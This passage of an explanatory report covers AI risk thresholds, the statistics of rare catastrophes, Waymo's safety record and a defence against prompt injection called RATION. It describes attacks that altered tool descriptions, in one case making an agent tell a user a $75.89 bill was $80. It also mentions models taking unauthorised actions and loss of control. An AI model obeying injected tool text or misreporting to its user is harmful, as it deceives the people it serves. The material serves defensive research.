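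Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks. On DTap, the hardest, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%, while the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 65.7% to 69.1%. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. One rival defence let through fewer attacks on DTap (11.2%), but its agent completed only 27.3% of the tasks.

| Controls in use | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, DTap telecom tasks |
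|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Explicit limits from the request | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Adding the list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Adding the three thresholds | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Most of the reduction came from the user's own request. The limits learned from past executions helped further, but the thresholds made no difference to attacks on the telecom tasks. The histories were also unusually good references, because they came from the same agent doing other tasks in the same benchmark.

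Attackers who knew how RATION worked and could try up to 200 times per task succeeded more often on the telecom tasks, in up to 15.7% of cases. All the successes from these repeated attempts involved changing the descriptions of the agent's tools, which Du and colleagues had assumed an attacker couldn't change. In one case, the agent looked up the correct bill of $75.89 but told the user it was $80, because a false tool description included an instruction to round up. RATION checks only the agent's tool calls, not what it tells the user. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each task, the success rate fell to 1.2%.

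Du and colleagues state two main limits of RATION. First, it can control only the risks its rules measure, and only as precisely as the tools allow. A tool that accepts any typed command, for example, gives the monitor little to check. Second, RATION needs past executions that are representative of each kind of task. Du and colleagues suggest that developers without such records could generate artificial requests instead, and that developers in fields such as finance or healthcare could add their own measures of risk.

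### What each limit covers

These methods limit different things, so passing one says little about the others.

| Method | What it limits | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy improvement | The chance of adopting a policy that is worse on average | Test data that represent future use |
| Conformal policy control | Average loss over all cases | A safe policy and records of its losses |
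| Consensus sampling | The chance that one output is harmful | At least s safe models |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | The same chance, plus the risk from the fallback step | Safe models that overlap enough |
| MARIA | Nothing; it reports differences | Measures that reflect the real risks |
| RATION | Particular tool calls, with checks on running totals | Clear requests and representative past executions |

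A low average failure rate can hide a group of cases with a very high one. If a medical system fails on 1% of common questions and 80% of rare ones, and 5% of questions are rare, its overall failure rate is 4.95%. The system would meet a 5% tolerance while failing most patients who ask rare questions. Prinster and colleagues accept that their guarantee is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population than for judging a single action.

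Consensus sampling does better here because its bound holds for each question separately. If two of three models are safe on a rare question, the chance of a harmful answer is low for that question too. But the bound treats each answer as either harmful or not, so it can't cover harm that arises only when several harmless-looking answers are combined. RATION's running totals can catch some such harm, such as that from repeated restarts. They are much less useful when a single action does the damage, because a disastrous payment adds the same amount to the tool-call count as a routine one.

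## The case for absolute limits

The limits described so far are set relative to an existing level of risk, whether from rival models, the technology of 2023 or the past conduct of a trusted policy. Some researchers object that a risk can be unacceptable even if everyone else is already taking it. They want developers to set a limit on the harm itself, ideally as a number.

### The moral objection to marginal risk

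The post *marginal risk is bs*, from a newsletter called The Real AI, makes this objection. Its author appears to be David Krueger, an AI researcher who links to the newsletter from his forum profile. Krueger imagines a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. If the laboratory learned that another was just as careless, nobody would think this made its own conduct acceptable. Krueger grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but he doubts that many people would accept it from someone who puts everyone's lives at risk.

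Krueger also thinks that marginal risk discourages cooperation. In his view, developers should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and judging each developer only by the risk it adds treats the total risk as normal. One commenter replied that people work on advanced AI because they believe their contribution improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticizing marginal risk as an institutional standard, not anyone's personal reasons.

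The laboratory example is a good objection to a rule that a developer must be no riskier than its rival, since the second laboratory would pass, but it is a weaker objection to a limit on added risk. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and with two, the chance that at least one does is about 21%. The second laboratory adds almost as much risk as the first, so a strict limit on added risk would stop it.

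Added risk is small when one source of harm can replace another, as it often can with misuse. It can also be small when several developers are each very likely to cause the same catastrophe, even though the total risk is then high. So the example fits accidents better than misuse, though Krueger's point about cooperation applies to both.

### Numerical tolerances in other industries

Safety regulators have set numerical limits on risk for decades. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew on a 2016 survey of limits on "societal risk", the risk of a single event that kills many people. For events with at least 1,000 deaths, the maximum tolerated probability ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year, or from about 1% to 1 in 100 million per century.

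The loosest limit came from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, whose work ranges from workplace safety to nuclear power. It set the figure in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter, although the International Maritime Organization still uses the original for some purposes. The strictest was a Czech limit for hazardous facilities, though it may be unrealistic for many of them. Regulators often add a second limit, usually about 100 times stricter than the maximum, below which they consider a risk "broadly acceptable".

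*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, gives further examples, including two from a 2020 survey by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

| Field | Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |
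| Nuclear plants, UK | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in 1 million per plant-year |

The British and Swiss limits for the same number of deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, so AI regulators have no single standard to copy. Some of the gap may come from what each limit covers, since a limit on fewer kinds of accident should be stricter. US rocket launches once had three limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced them with one combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the sum of the three.

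Some regulators are also stricter about larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit for an accident that kills 10 people is 1 in 100,000 a year, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit 100 times stricter. The limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is 1 in a billion a year. Extending this formula to the deaths of all 8 billion people would give a limit of about 1 in 6 × 10²² a year, and no evidence could confirm that a risk was that low.

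### What the proposals for AI would limit

Anderson-Samways and colleagues applied these tolerances to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which at the time were tiers of dangerous capability that triggered stricter safeguards. They tentatively suggested setting the threshold for the fourth level within the range of maximum tolerances and the threshold for the third level 100 times lower. Both thresholds would apply to a model's risk before safeguards. If Anthropic set the fourth level at 1 in 10,000 a year, a model with a risk of 1 in 5,000 would reach it, while one with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would reach only the third.

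Anthropic tentatively set the threshold for the fourth level at the point where AI became the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that AI added as much risk as everything else combined. A 2017 estimate put the yearly chance, without AI, of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people at over 1%. AI could then add another 1% a year, 100 times the loosest limit in the survey, before it reached the threshold.

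They also objected that a proportional threshold would let a company pick whichever estimate of the existing risk suited it, and would move for reasons unrelated to AI. If biotechnology raised the other risks to 10% a year, AI would have to add 10% to reach the fourth level. If the other risks fell far enough, a model could reach that level without becoming more dangerous.

The "absolute" limit that Koessler and colleagues recommend is still a comparison. Their example, a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI, is a difference limit with a pre-AI baseline and a fixed margin. When AI worsens an existing risk, they also favour measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A limit of this kind doesn't cap risk from all sources, but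 with a pre-AI baseline it meets Krueger's main objection, because a rival's recklessness can't make a new model look safer.

A regulator can also use a comparison to set a fixed limit. According to *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a forum post that lists safety limits from many fields, the US nuclear regulator's goal was for a plant to add less than 0.1% to the background risk of death from accidents or cancer. Analysts converted this into absolute figures using American data from the 1980s, and those figures are still in use. For example, if the background risk was 2 in 1,000 a year, the limit would be 2 in a million and would stay there even if the background risk later doubled.

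### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds mainly because these thresholds concern harm to society, whereas a model's capabilities are only a proxy for that harm. Risk thresholds also allow a company to compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, and divide its safety budget accordingly. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to justify whatever risk it later estimates. A regulator that sets only the limit can let developers find the cheapest safeguards that meet it.

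A company that can't change a fixed limit, however, has a reason to lower its risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to divide the work of estimating. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge how much a model helps someone think of the attack, acquire the material, grow it, prepare it and release it.

Another difficulty is that people can use a general-purpose model in countless ways, so someone must decide which harms count. One option is to count only direct harms, which would include an attack carried out with a model's help but not harm to workers displaced by AI.

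Choosing the number also means deciding how to weigh deaths against benefits. Maritime regulators based their estimate of an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit on aviation, using company revenues to measure the benefits. This would be harder for AI, since revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific advance. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make such judgements implicitly every time they release a model.

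They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk. It would then identify how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and work out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level without further safeguards.

Suppose the limit on added risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and analysts expect one serious attempt a year to build a certain weapon. The company should then strengthen its safeguards before a model can raise an attempt's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. If the analysts expect ten attempts a year, the capability threshold should be ten times stricter, at 1 in 100,000. The company still has to estimate the number of attempts, but it can do so before it has a finished model it wants to release.

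Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should not settle a decision until the estimates are more reliable. For now, a company whose model exceeded a risk threshold might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release.

### Can anyone supply the numbers?

The strongest reason for this caution is the lack of reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe, which is also what makes comparison appealing. Researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and no one has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A developer could claim to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and critics might have no evidence to disprove it.

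Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most public attempts to estimate AI risk measure only what models can do. Estimating risk also requires information about attackers, their targets and the damage an attack could do.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates a range of possible risks and the probability of each part of that range. For one type of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each risk factor and gave a confidence interval for each estimate. To cover more scenarios, the researchers also experimented with language models as estimators, and one expert checked the models' figures for implausible values. The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a possible value for every factor and calculates the resulting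 risk.

Such a range can easily be too wide to settle whether a model meets a limit. Suppose a risk is the product of five factors, and experts are 90% confident they know each one to within a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction. A middle estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year then has a 90% range from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 8,600. The lower end of that range is acceptable under the British standard for transporting dangerous substances, but the upper end is unacceptable.

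If one mistaken assumption affected all five factors in the same way, the range would be much wider, from about 1 in 24 million to 1 in 400. Touzet and colleagues warn that published estimates tend to neglect such dependencies.

A regulator could handle the uncertainty by applying the limit to the upper end of the range. In the case with independent errors, the model would fail a limit of 1 in 10,000, even though its average estimated risk is about 3 in 100,000. This approach gives developers a reason to gather better evidence, since a narrower range would let more models pass, but it also blocks some models that are safe enough. Koessler and colleagues think a larger margin of safety is prudent when the possible harm is severe and irreversible.

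Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, don't accept uncertainty as a reason to leave the numbers out. MIRI published their essay, though it speaks only for its three authors. They examined safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it. They want each developer to publish:

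- the total risk it expects to create
- how reliable its safeguards are
- how often its tests are likely to miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and what balance it accepts between the two
- how much risk it will accept after safeguards
- how it arrived at these figures

The total should include dangers that nobody has identified yet. Anthropic, for example, had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that Anthropic could justify the omission by showing that the risk was below some stated percentage, but not by saying that it did not understand the risk. Even if critics disputed the company's figures, the public would be able to debate them.

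They also predict that honest estimates would show current AI development to be reckless. That prediction depends on their view that disaster is very likely, but the case for publishing estimates holds without that view. A rough guess can be useful in public debate even if it is too weak a basis for deciding whether a company may legally release a model. Anthropic no longer promises to meet an absolute standard on its own. It now reports absolute risk but weighs it against benefits.

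Some absolute limits don't require probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which engineers can check a design against without knowing how often each part fails. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine guarantees of this kind with estimates of probability. Developers can't yet offer similar guarantees for large AI models, because the models' inner workings come from training rather than part-by-part design. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proved safe.

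### A ceiling with a comparison below it

Regulators can use both an absolute limit and a relative one. Many industries already use two thresholds. A risk above the upper one is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If a risk falls between the two, the company must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safeguards until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The approach dates to a British law of 1974. Critics call it vague and say it can discourage innovation. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators could, in theory, use a different test between the two thresholds, and a comparison with a reference is one candidate.

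With a ceiling C, such a rule would have two parts:

R(new) ≤ C and R(new) ≤ R(ref) + m

Suppose the ceiling is 100 in a million a year and the margin is 10 in a million.

| Risk of the reference, per million | Highest risk allowed by comparison alone | Highest risk allowed by the combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 95 | 105 | 100 |
| 150 | 160 | 100 |

When the reference is fairly safe, the relative limit is stricter than the absolute one and stops a developer from letting risk rise all the way to the absolute limit. The absolute limit is the stricter one if the reference is dangerous.

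In the last row, the reference has a risk of 150 in a million, and the combined rule forbids a new system with a risk of 120, even though it is safer. This would be a mistake if the new system replaced the old one, as a new train usually does, because the ban would keep the more dangerous system in use. But a new AI model usually joins its rivals on the market without replacing any of them. A regulator could therefore limit exceptions to the ceiling to cases where the developer withdraws the more dangerous system.

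The EU's Code of Practice comes close to a combined rule, since even a "similarly safe or safer" model must have acceptable risks. But the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies that sign the Code must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk they identify.

CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a report from a European think tank, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk for nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators set the limits for AI too, since regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm would fall on the public. A company that sets its own absolute limit can raise it whenever a rival does, and the limit then becomes relative.

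## Whether a comparison can detect rare events

A few thousand trials may be enough to tell whether a system complies with a risk limit if the failures are common. If they happen once in 10 million tasks, like the catastrophes in the earlier example with two kinds of failure, the evaluator needs tens or hundreds of millions of trials, or some substitute for them.

### How much a clean record proves

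Suppose a system fails with probability p on each task, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record, set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10 million takes 30 million tasks without a failure, or more than eight years at 10,000 tasks a day.

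One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator needs 47 million tasks. A safe system can easily have one failure. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million tasks without one. Its rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the limit to raise that chance to 80%.

### Detecting a doubling

The rule of three tests a system against a fixed number, whereas a relative limit compares two rates that may both be uncertain. Let λ be the number of catastrophes expected in the reference's trials. A new system that is k times as dangerous should have about kλ in the same number of tasks. The evaluator can compare the two counts by taking the logarithm of their ratio, which has a standard error of about

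√( 1/λ + 1/(kλ) )

Suppose the evaluator uses a two-sided 5% test and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Then ln k has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance), so

λ = (1 + 1/k) × (2.8 / ln k)²

Detecting a doubling of the reference's catastrophe rate requires λ, the number of catastrophes expected from the reference during the test, to be about 24.5. If the reference causes a catastrophe once in 10 million tasks, each system has to run 245 million tasks.

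| Increase to detect | Catastrophes expected from the reference | Tasks for each system |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 | 16.5 billion |
| 50% | 80 | 800 million |
| Double | 24.5 | 245 million |
| Triple | 8.7 | 87 million |

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough for counts as small as those in the last row.

A shorter test that finds no significant difference does not show that the new system complies. Suppose a developer has to prove that its system is less than twice as dangerous as the reference, and the two are in fact equally dangerous. To have an 80% chance of proving this with 95% confidence, the developer needs a test long enough that about 26 catastrophes are expected from each system. The evidence needed is therefore about the same whoever has to supply it, but the result when the evidence is missing depends on who had to supply it.

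Detecting an increase is easier if the reference's rate is already known almost exactly. The term 1/λ then drops out, and detecting a doubling takes a third as many tasks, about 82 million, all done by the new system. Human drivers are a reference of this kind. In an illustration from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, its cars had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in 71.1 million miles, 71% fewer than human drivers would have had. Once the human record passed 100 million miles, adding more human miles hardly reduced the uncertainty.

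### The driving record

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles at the time. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than this. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires observing about 96 deaths.

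Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, which is almost the first of these distances. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts and 95% intervals below are calculated from its published crash reductions, assuming the human crash rate is exact.

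| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The evidence on injuries is strong, and chance can't explain the gap in serious crashes either. But Waymo had only three serious crashes, so small errors in the count matter more. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

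The totals also combine very different results. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that this was still true of the June figures. Waymo counts fatal crashes among the serious ones, so at most three of the serious crashes it recorded can have been fatal. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died over the same distance, though that rate includes motorways and Waymo's figures cover only city streets. So the record can't show directly whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The drop in serious crashes is good indirect evidence that they do,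 provided that fatal crashes have fallen too.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of US car insurers, supports the general picture. It examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), it found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, but that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human one. The Austin figure means little on its own, because Waymo had only about 64 crashes in the whole study and detecting a 4% difference reliably would take thousands.

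Both studies were possible only because the cars were already on the road. Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough before release, using tests and a structured safety argument rather than its crash comparison. The crash record later provides evidence for or against that decision. Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars slightly safer than people prevents more injuries than waiting years for much safer ones. In that modelling, demanding proof first can lead to more injuries, but this assumes that the early cars are in fact safer.

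Waymo's record combines every software version it has used, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. A new version could therefore be worse than the last for some time without much effect on the total. Suppose the reference were Waymo's own past record of three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. By the formula above, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 2.2 billion miles each for the reference and the new version, and a safer reference would require even more. Waymo added about 51 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace the new version would need 11 years to reach 2.2 billion.

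### Which human drivers?

The choice of reference changes the size of the reduction even when Waymo's own crash rate hardly changes. Waymo gives these rates for crashes with any reported injury, per million miles:

| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but their advantage over human drivers was smaller in Phoenix because human drivers also had fewer there. Waymo advises against using a national average for this reason. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

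Reporting rules also affect the comparison. Waymo must report any physical contact that causes damage or injury, while people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this. Without the correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo has no good estimate of how many serious crashes or airbag deployments go unreported, so it doesn't correct those rates and may understate the reductions.

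Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver is too easy a reference. The human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. By that measure, the age of the human-driven cars accounts for only a small part of the gap.

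Inattention is harder to remove from the comparison. Waymo has compared its collision avoidance with that of a model driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard, but nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate. To match Waymo's figures, such drivers would need to have injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average driver. They might do so on some roads, but the available data can't show whether they do.

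### A trial with 153 novices

Cars produce evidence about their safety as they drive, but researchers have to rely on a trial with harmless tasks to find out whether a language model would help someone make a biological weapon. Even a large trial provides little evidence compared with the driving record.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with language models or with ordinary internet resources alone. The tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The primary measure was how many people completed the whole workflow. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), and in the other group, 5 of 76 did (6.6%).

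The trial therefore found no significant difference, but nine successes are too few to estimate the effect precisely. On these counts, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. If language models doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Hong and colleagues learned more from the data by pooling the separate tasks. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If their statistical model is right, a threefold increase on a typical task is unlikely, but anything from a 26% decrease to a 2.6-fold increase remains plausible.

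Suppose a regulator allows a model to make success at most twice as likely as the reference tools do. The interval contains values on both sides of 2, so the trial doesn't show whether the models comply. They would clearly have passed a limit of 3, but only for a typical task. If an attack takes three steps and a model helps equally with each, the ratios multiply. A ratio of 1.4 per step becomes 2.7 overall, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 18. The true upper end is probably lower, because a step that novices already complete half the time can't become more than twice as likely to succeed.

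Even a precise ratio of success rates would not capture changes in the number of attempts or the damage per success. The trial used language models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much newer ones would help.

### Conditional value at risk

An evaluator who cares about severe failures can compare the worst cases instead of the average. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks with these losses:

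| Loss per task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 940 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 5 |

The average loss is 0.69. The worst 5% of cases are 50 tasks: the five losses of 100, the fifteen of 10 and thirty of the losses of 1. Their losses total 680, so the CVaR is 680 / 50 = 13.6. A relative limit could cap how far the new system's CVaR may exceed the reference's.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate CVaR in a way that also works when many cases have the same loss:

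CVaR = min over η of [ η + average of max(0, L − η) / (1 − α) ]

L is the loss on a case, and α is 0.95 for the worst 5%. The cut-off η that gives the formula its smallest value is where the worst 5% begins. In the example, this cut-off is 1. The losses above it exceed it by 630 in total, or 0.63 averaged over all tasks, so the result is 1 + 0.63 / 0.05 = 13.6, as before.

READY, a framework from the company Scale AI, tests whether an organisation can rely on an AI agent together with the people who review its work. An evaluator uses one set of cases to choose a rule for which results should go to a human reviewer, then tests that rule, unchanged, on cases that were held back. The procedure for tail risk has four steps.

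1. Before seeing the results, the evaluator states how to measure loss, which share of worst cases to examine, how much risk is acceptable and how confident the conclusion must be.
2. The evaluator calculates the CVaR on the held-back cases.
3. To see how much the result depends on chance, the evaluator draws many new samples from the same cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the CVaR each time. This technique, called the bootstrap, gives an upper confidence limit.
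4. The system passes only if that upper limit is within the stated tolerance.

The evaluator must also report how many cases contribute to the tail. If there are too few to estimate an upper limit precisely enough, the correct result under READY is "insufficient evidence", and the evaluator may not relax the tolerance to get a pass. In a case study on auditing medical records, Chatrath and colleagues held back 375 cases, which was enough to test for a success rate of 76%, but the worst 1% would have been only about four cases.

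Reporting "insufficient evidence" is more honest than reporting a pass based on four cases, and the same category would suit the laboratory trial under a limit of 2. But counting tail cases does not reveal a kind of failure that never occurred in the sample. With 100,000 cases, the worst 1% contains 1,000 observations. If none of them is a catastrophe, no bootstrap sample can contain one either, and the bootstrap's upper limit may be far too low. An evaluator would have to combine the bootstrap with something like the rule of three, which, after 100,000 cases without a catastrophe, still allows a rate of about 1 in 33,000.

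Chatrath and colleagues also warn that running an agent ten times on the same task doesn't produce ten independent cases, and neither does giving it ten tasks about the same patient. If the evaluator assumes rather than measures the share of errors that human reviewers will catch, any tail-risk figure depends on that assumption.

### Substitutes for waiting

When catastrophes are too rare to count, evaluators can study more frequent events instead. Each substitute gives results sooner but requires an assumption about how it relates to the catastrophe.

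Near misses and minor accidents are the most direct substitute. Suppose one in 1,000 near misses leads to a disaster. If that fraction is the same for both systems, an evaluator who finds that the new system has half as many near misses as the reference can expect it to have half as many disasters.

Waymo's figures show that the share of injury crashes that are serious can differ between an AI system and people. About 5.7% of the injury crashes expected from people are serious. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. A gap that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Assuming the same share for both therefore made Waymo look more dangerous than it was. The same assumption would make a system look safer than it is if it rarely makes small mistakes but occasionally makes a terrible one.

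The reference may not have a record of near misses either. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo includes in this measure, the collision changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. Waymo says nobody can estimate a comparable human figure with much certainty.

In a stress test, the evaluator instead creates the dangerous situation on purpose. If a situation arises once in a million tasks and the system fails in it 30% of the time, it causes about 3 failures in 10 million tasks. The evaluator can measure the 30% with a few hundred tests. If two systems meet the situation equally often, the evaluator can compare the risk it poses for each without knowing how often it arises, because the frequency cancels out of the ratio of their failure rates.

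Waymo used this approach by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that Waymo's cars would prevent many of the fatal crashes that people cause. But the test can't detect crashes that only a machine would cause, because every case came from human driving.

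Stress tests on simulated futures have the same limit in a more general form. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes running an AI system's decision rule through many possible worlds drawn from a "scenario generator". A rule is eligible for use only if its estimated CVaR and chance of breaking a constraint are both below set thresholds. This can expose differences that an average would hide, but only among the scenarios the generator can produce. If the designer has left out a kind of disaster, running more simulations will not find it. If the generator produces it ten times too rarely, the estimated risk from it will be about ten times too low. Touzet and colleagues also doubt that watching a model in the laboratory can give certainty about what it will do elsewhere.

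The third substitute is to extrapolate from frequent failures to rare ones, which requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Suppose losses above 10 occur once in 1,000 tasks and losses above 100 once in 10,000. If each tenfold increase in size makes a loss ten times rarer, losses above 1,000 occur once in 100,000 tasks. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more likely than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. An exponential tail fits the same two observations but implies that losses above 1,000 occur once in 100 trillion tasks. The evaluator can't determine from the observed failures which tail is right.

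Engineers often estimate how often a system will fail from how often its parts fail. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in 1,000 times, they fail together once in a million. Testing each one separately takes only thousands of trials. But if one in ten failures of the first safeguard has a cause that also disables the second, they fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. An evaluator comparing two AI systems would need to know whether their safeguards share weaknesses to the same extent.

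### Harms without a reference rate

Some harms have no usable reference rate. The main example is loss of control, which has no pre-AI baseline. Earlier AI models don't supply a rate either if none of them has caused such an event.

Suppose the previous model completed 10 million tasks without a loss of control and the new one has completed 1 million. The rule of three gives upper bounds of 3 in 10 million for the first model's rate and 3 in 1 million for the second's. Both true rates could be zero, or the new model's could be thousands of times higher. The evaluator therefore can't tell whether the new model meets any limit on the ratio, and a limit on the difference again becomes an absolute limit.

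Even those upper bounds may be too low, because the rule of three assumes that tasks are independent and resemble future use. Copies of one model share the same weights, so a flaw that appears under some condition could appear in all of them at once. Ten million tasks in which that condition never arose provide almost no evidence about the flaw. A model that only answers questions has few opportunities to escape human control, so its clean record is poor evidence about an agent that can run code and spend money.

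Touzet and colleagues recommend describing step by step how such harms could happen and estimating how likely and how severe each step would be. When numbers aren't available, an assessor can use broad categories instead. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. A relative rule could forbid a new model from moving into a higher category, but if the categories are wide enough to reflect the uncertainty, the risk might double without leaving its category.

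Developers can also compare warning signs, such as how often each model takes actions its user did not authorise. If the new model does so in 40 of 10,000 tests and the old one in 20, the difference is statistically significant and gives the developer a good reason to investigate. But this method relies on near misses, and there are no past disasters to calibrate it against. No one knows how many unauthorised actions correspond to one loss of control, or whether a model capable of causing one would show the warning signs in a test.

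## What selection does to the probability of rare events

Testing seldom reveals how often a system causes a catastrophe, so a designer may instead limit how far the system can depart from a trusted reference. But a system that searches for the best option within that limit chooses differently from the reference. If catastrophic options score well, the search makes them more likely than they are under the reference, and it can do so without breaking the limit.

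### Amplification under a ratio bound

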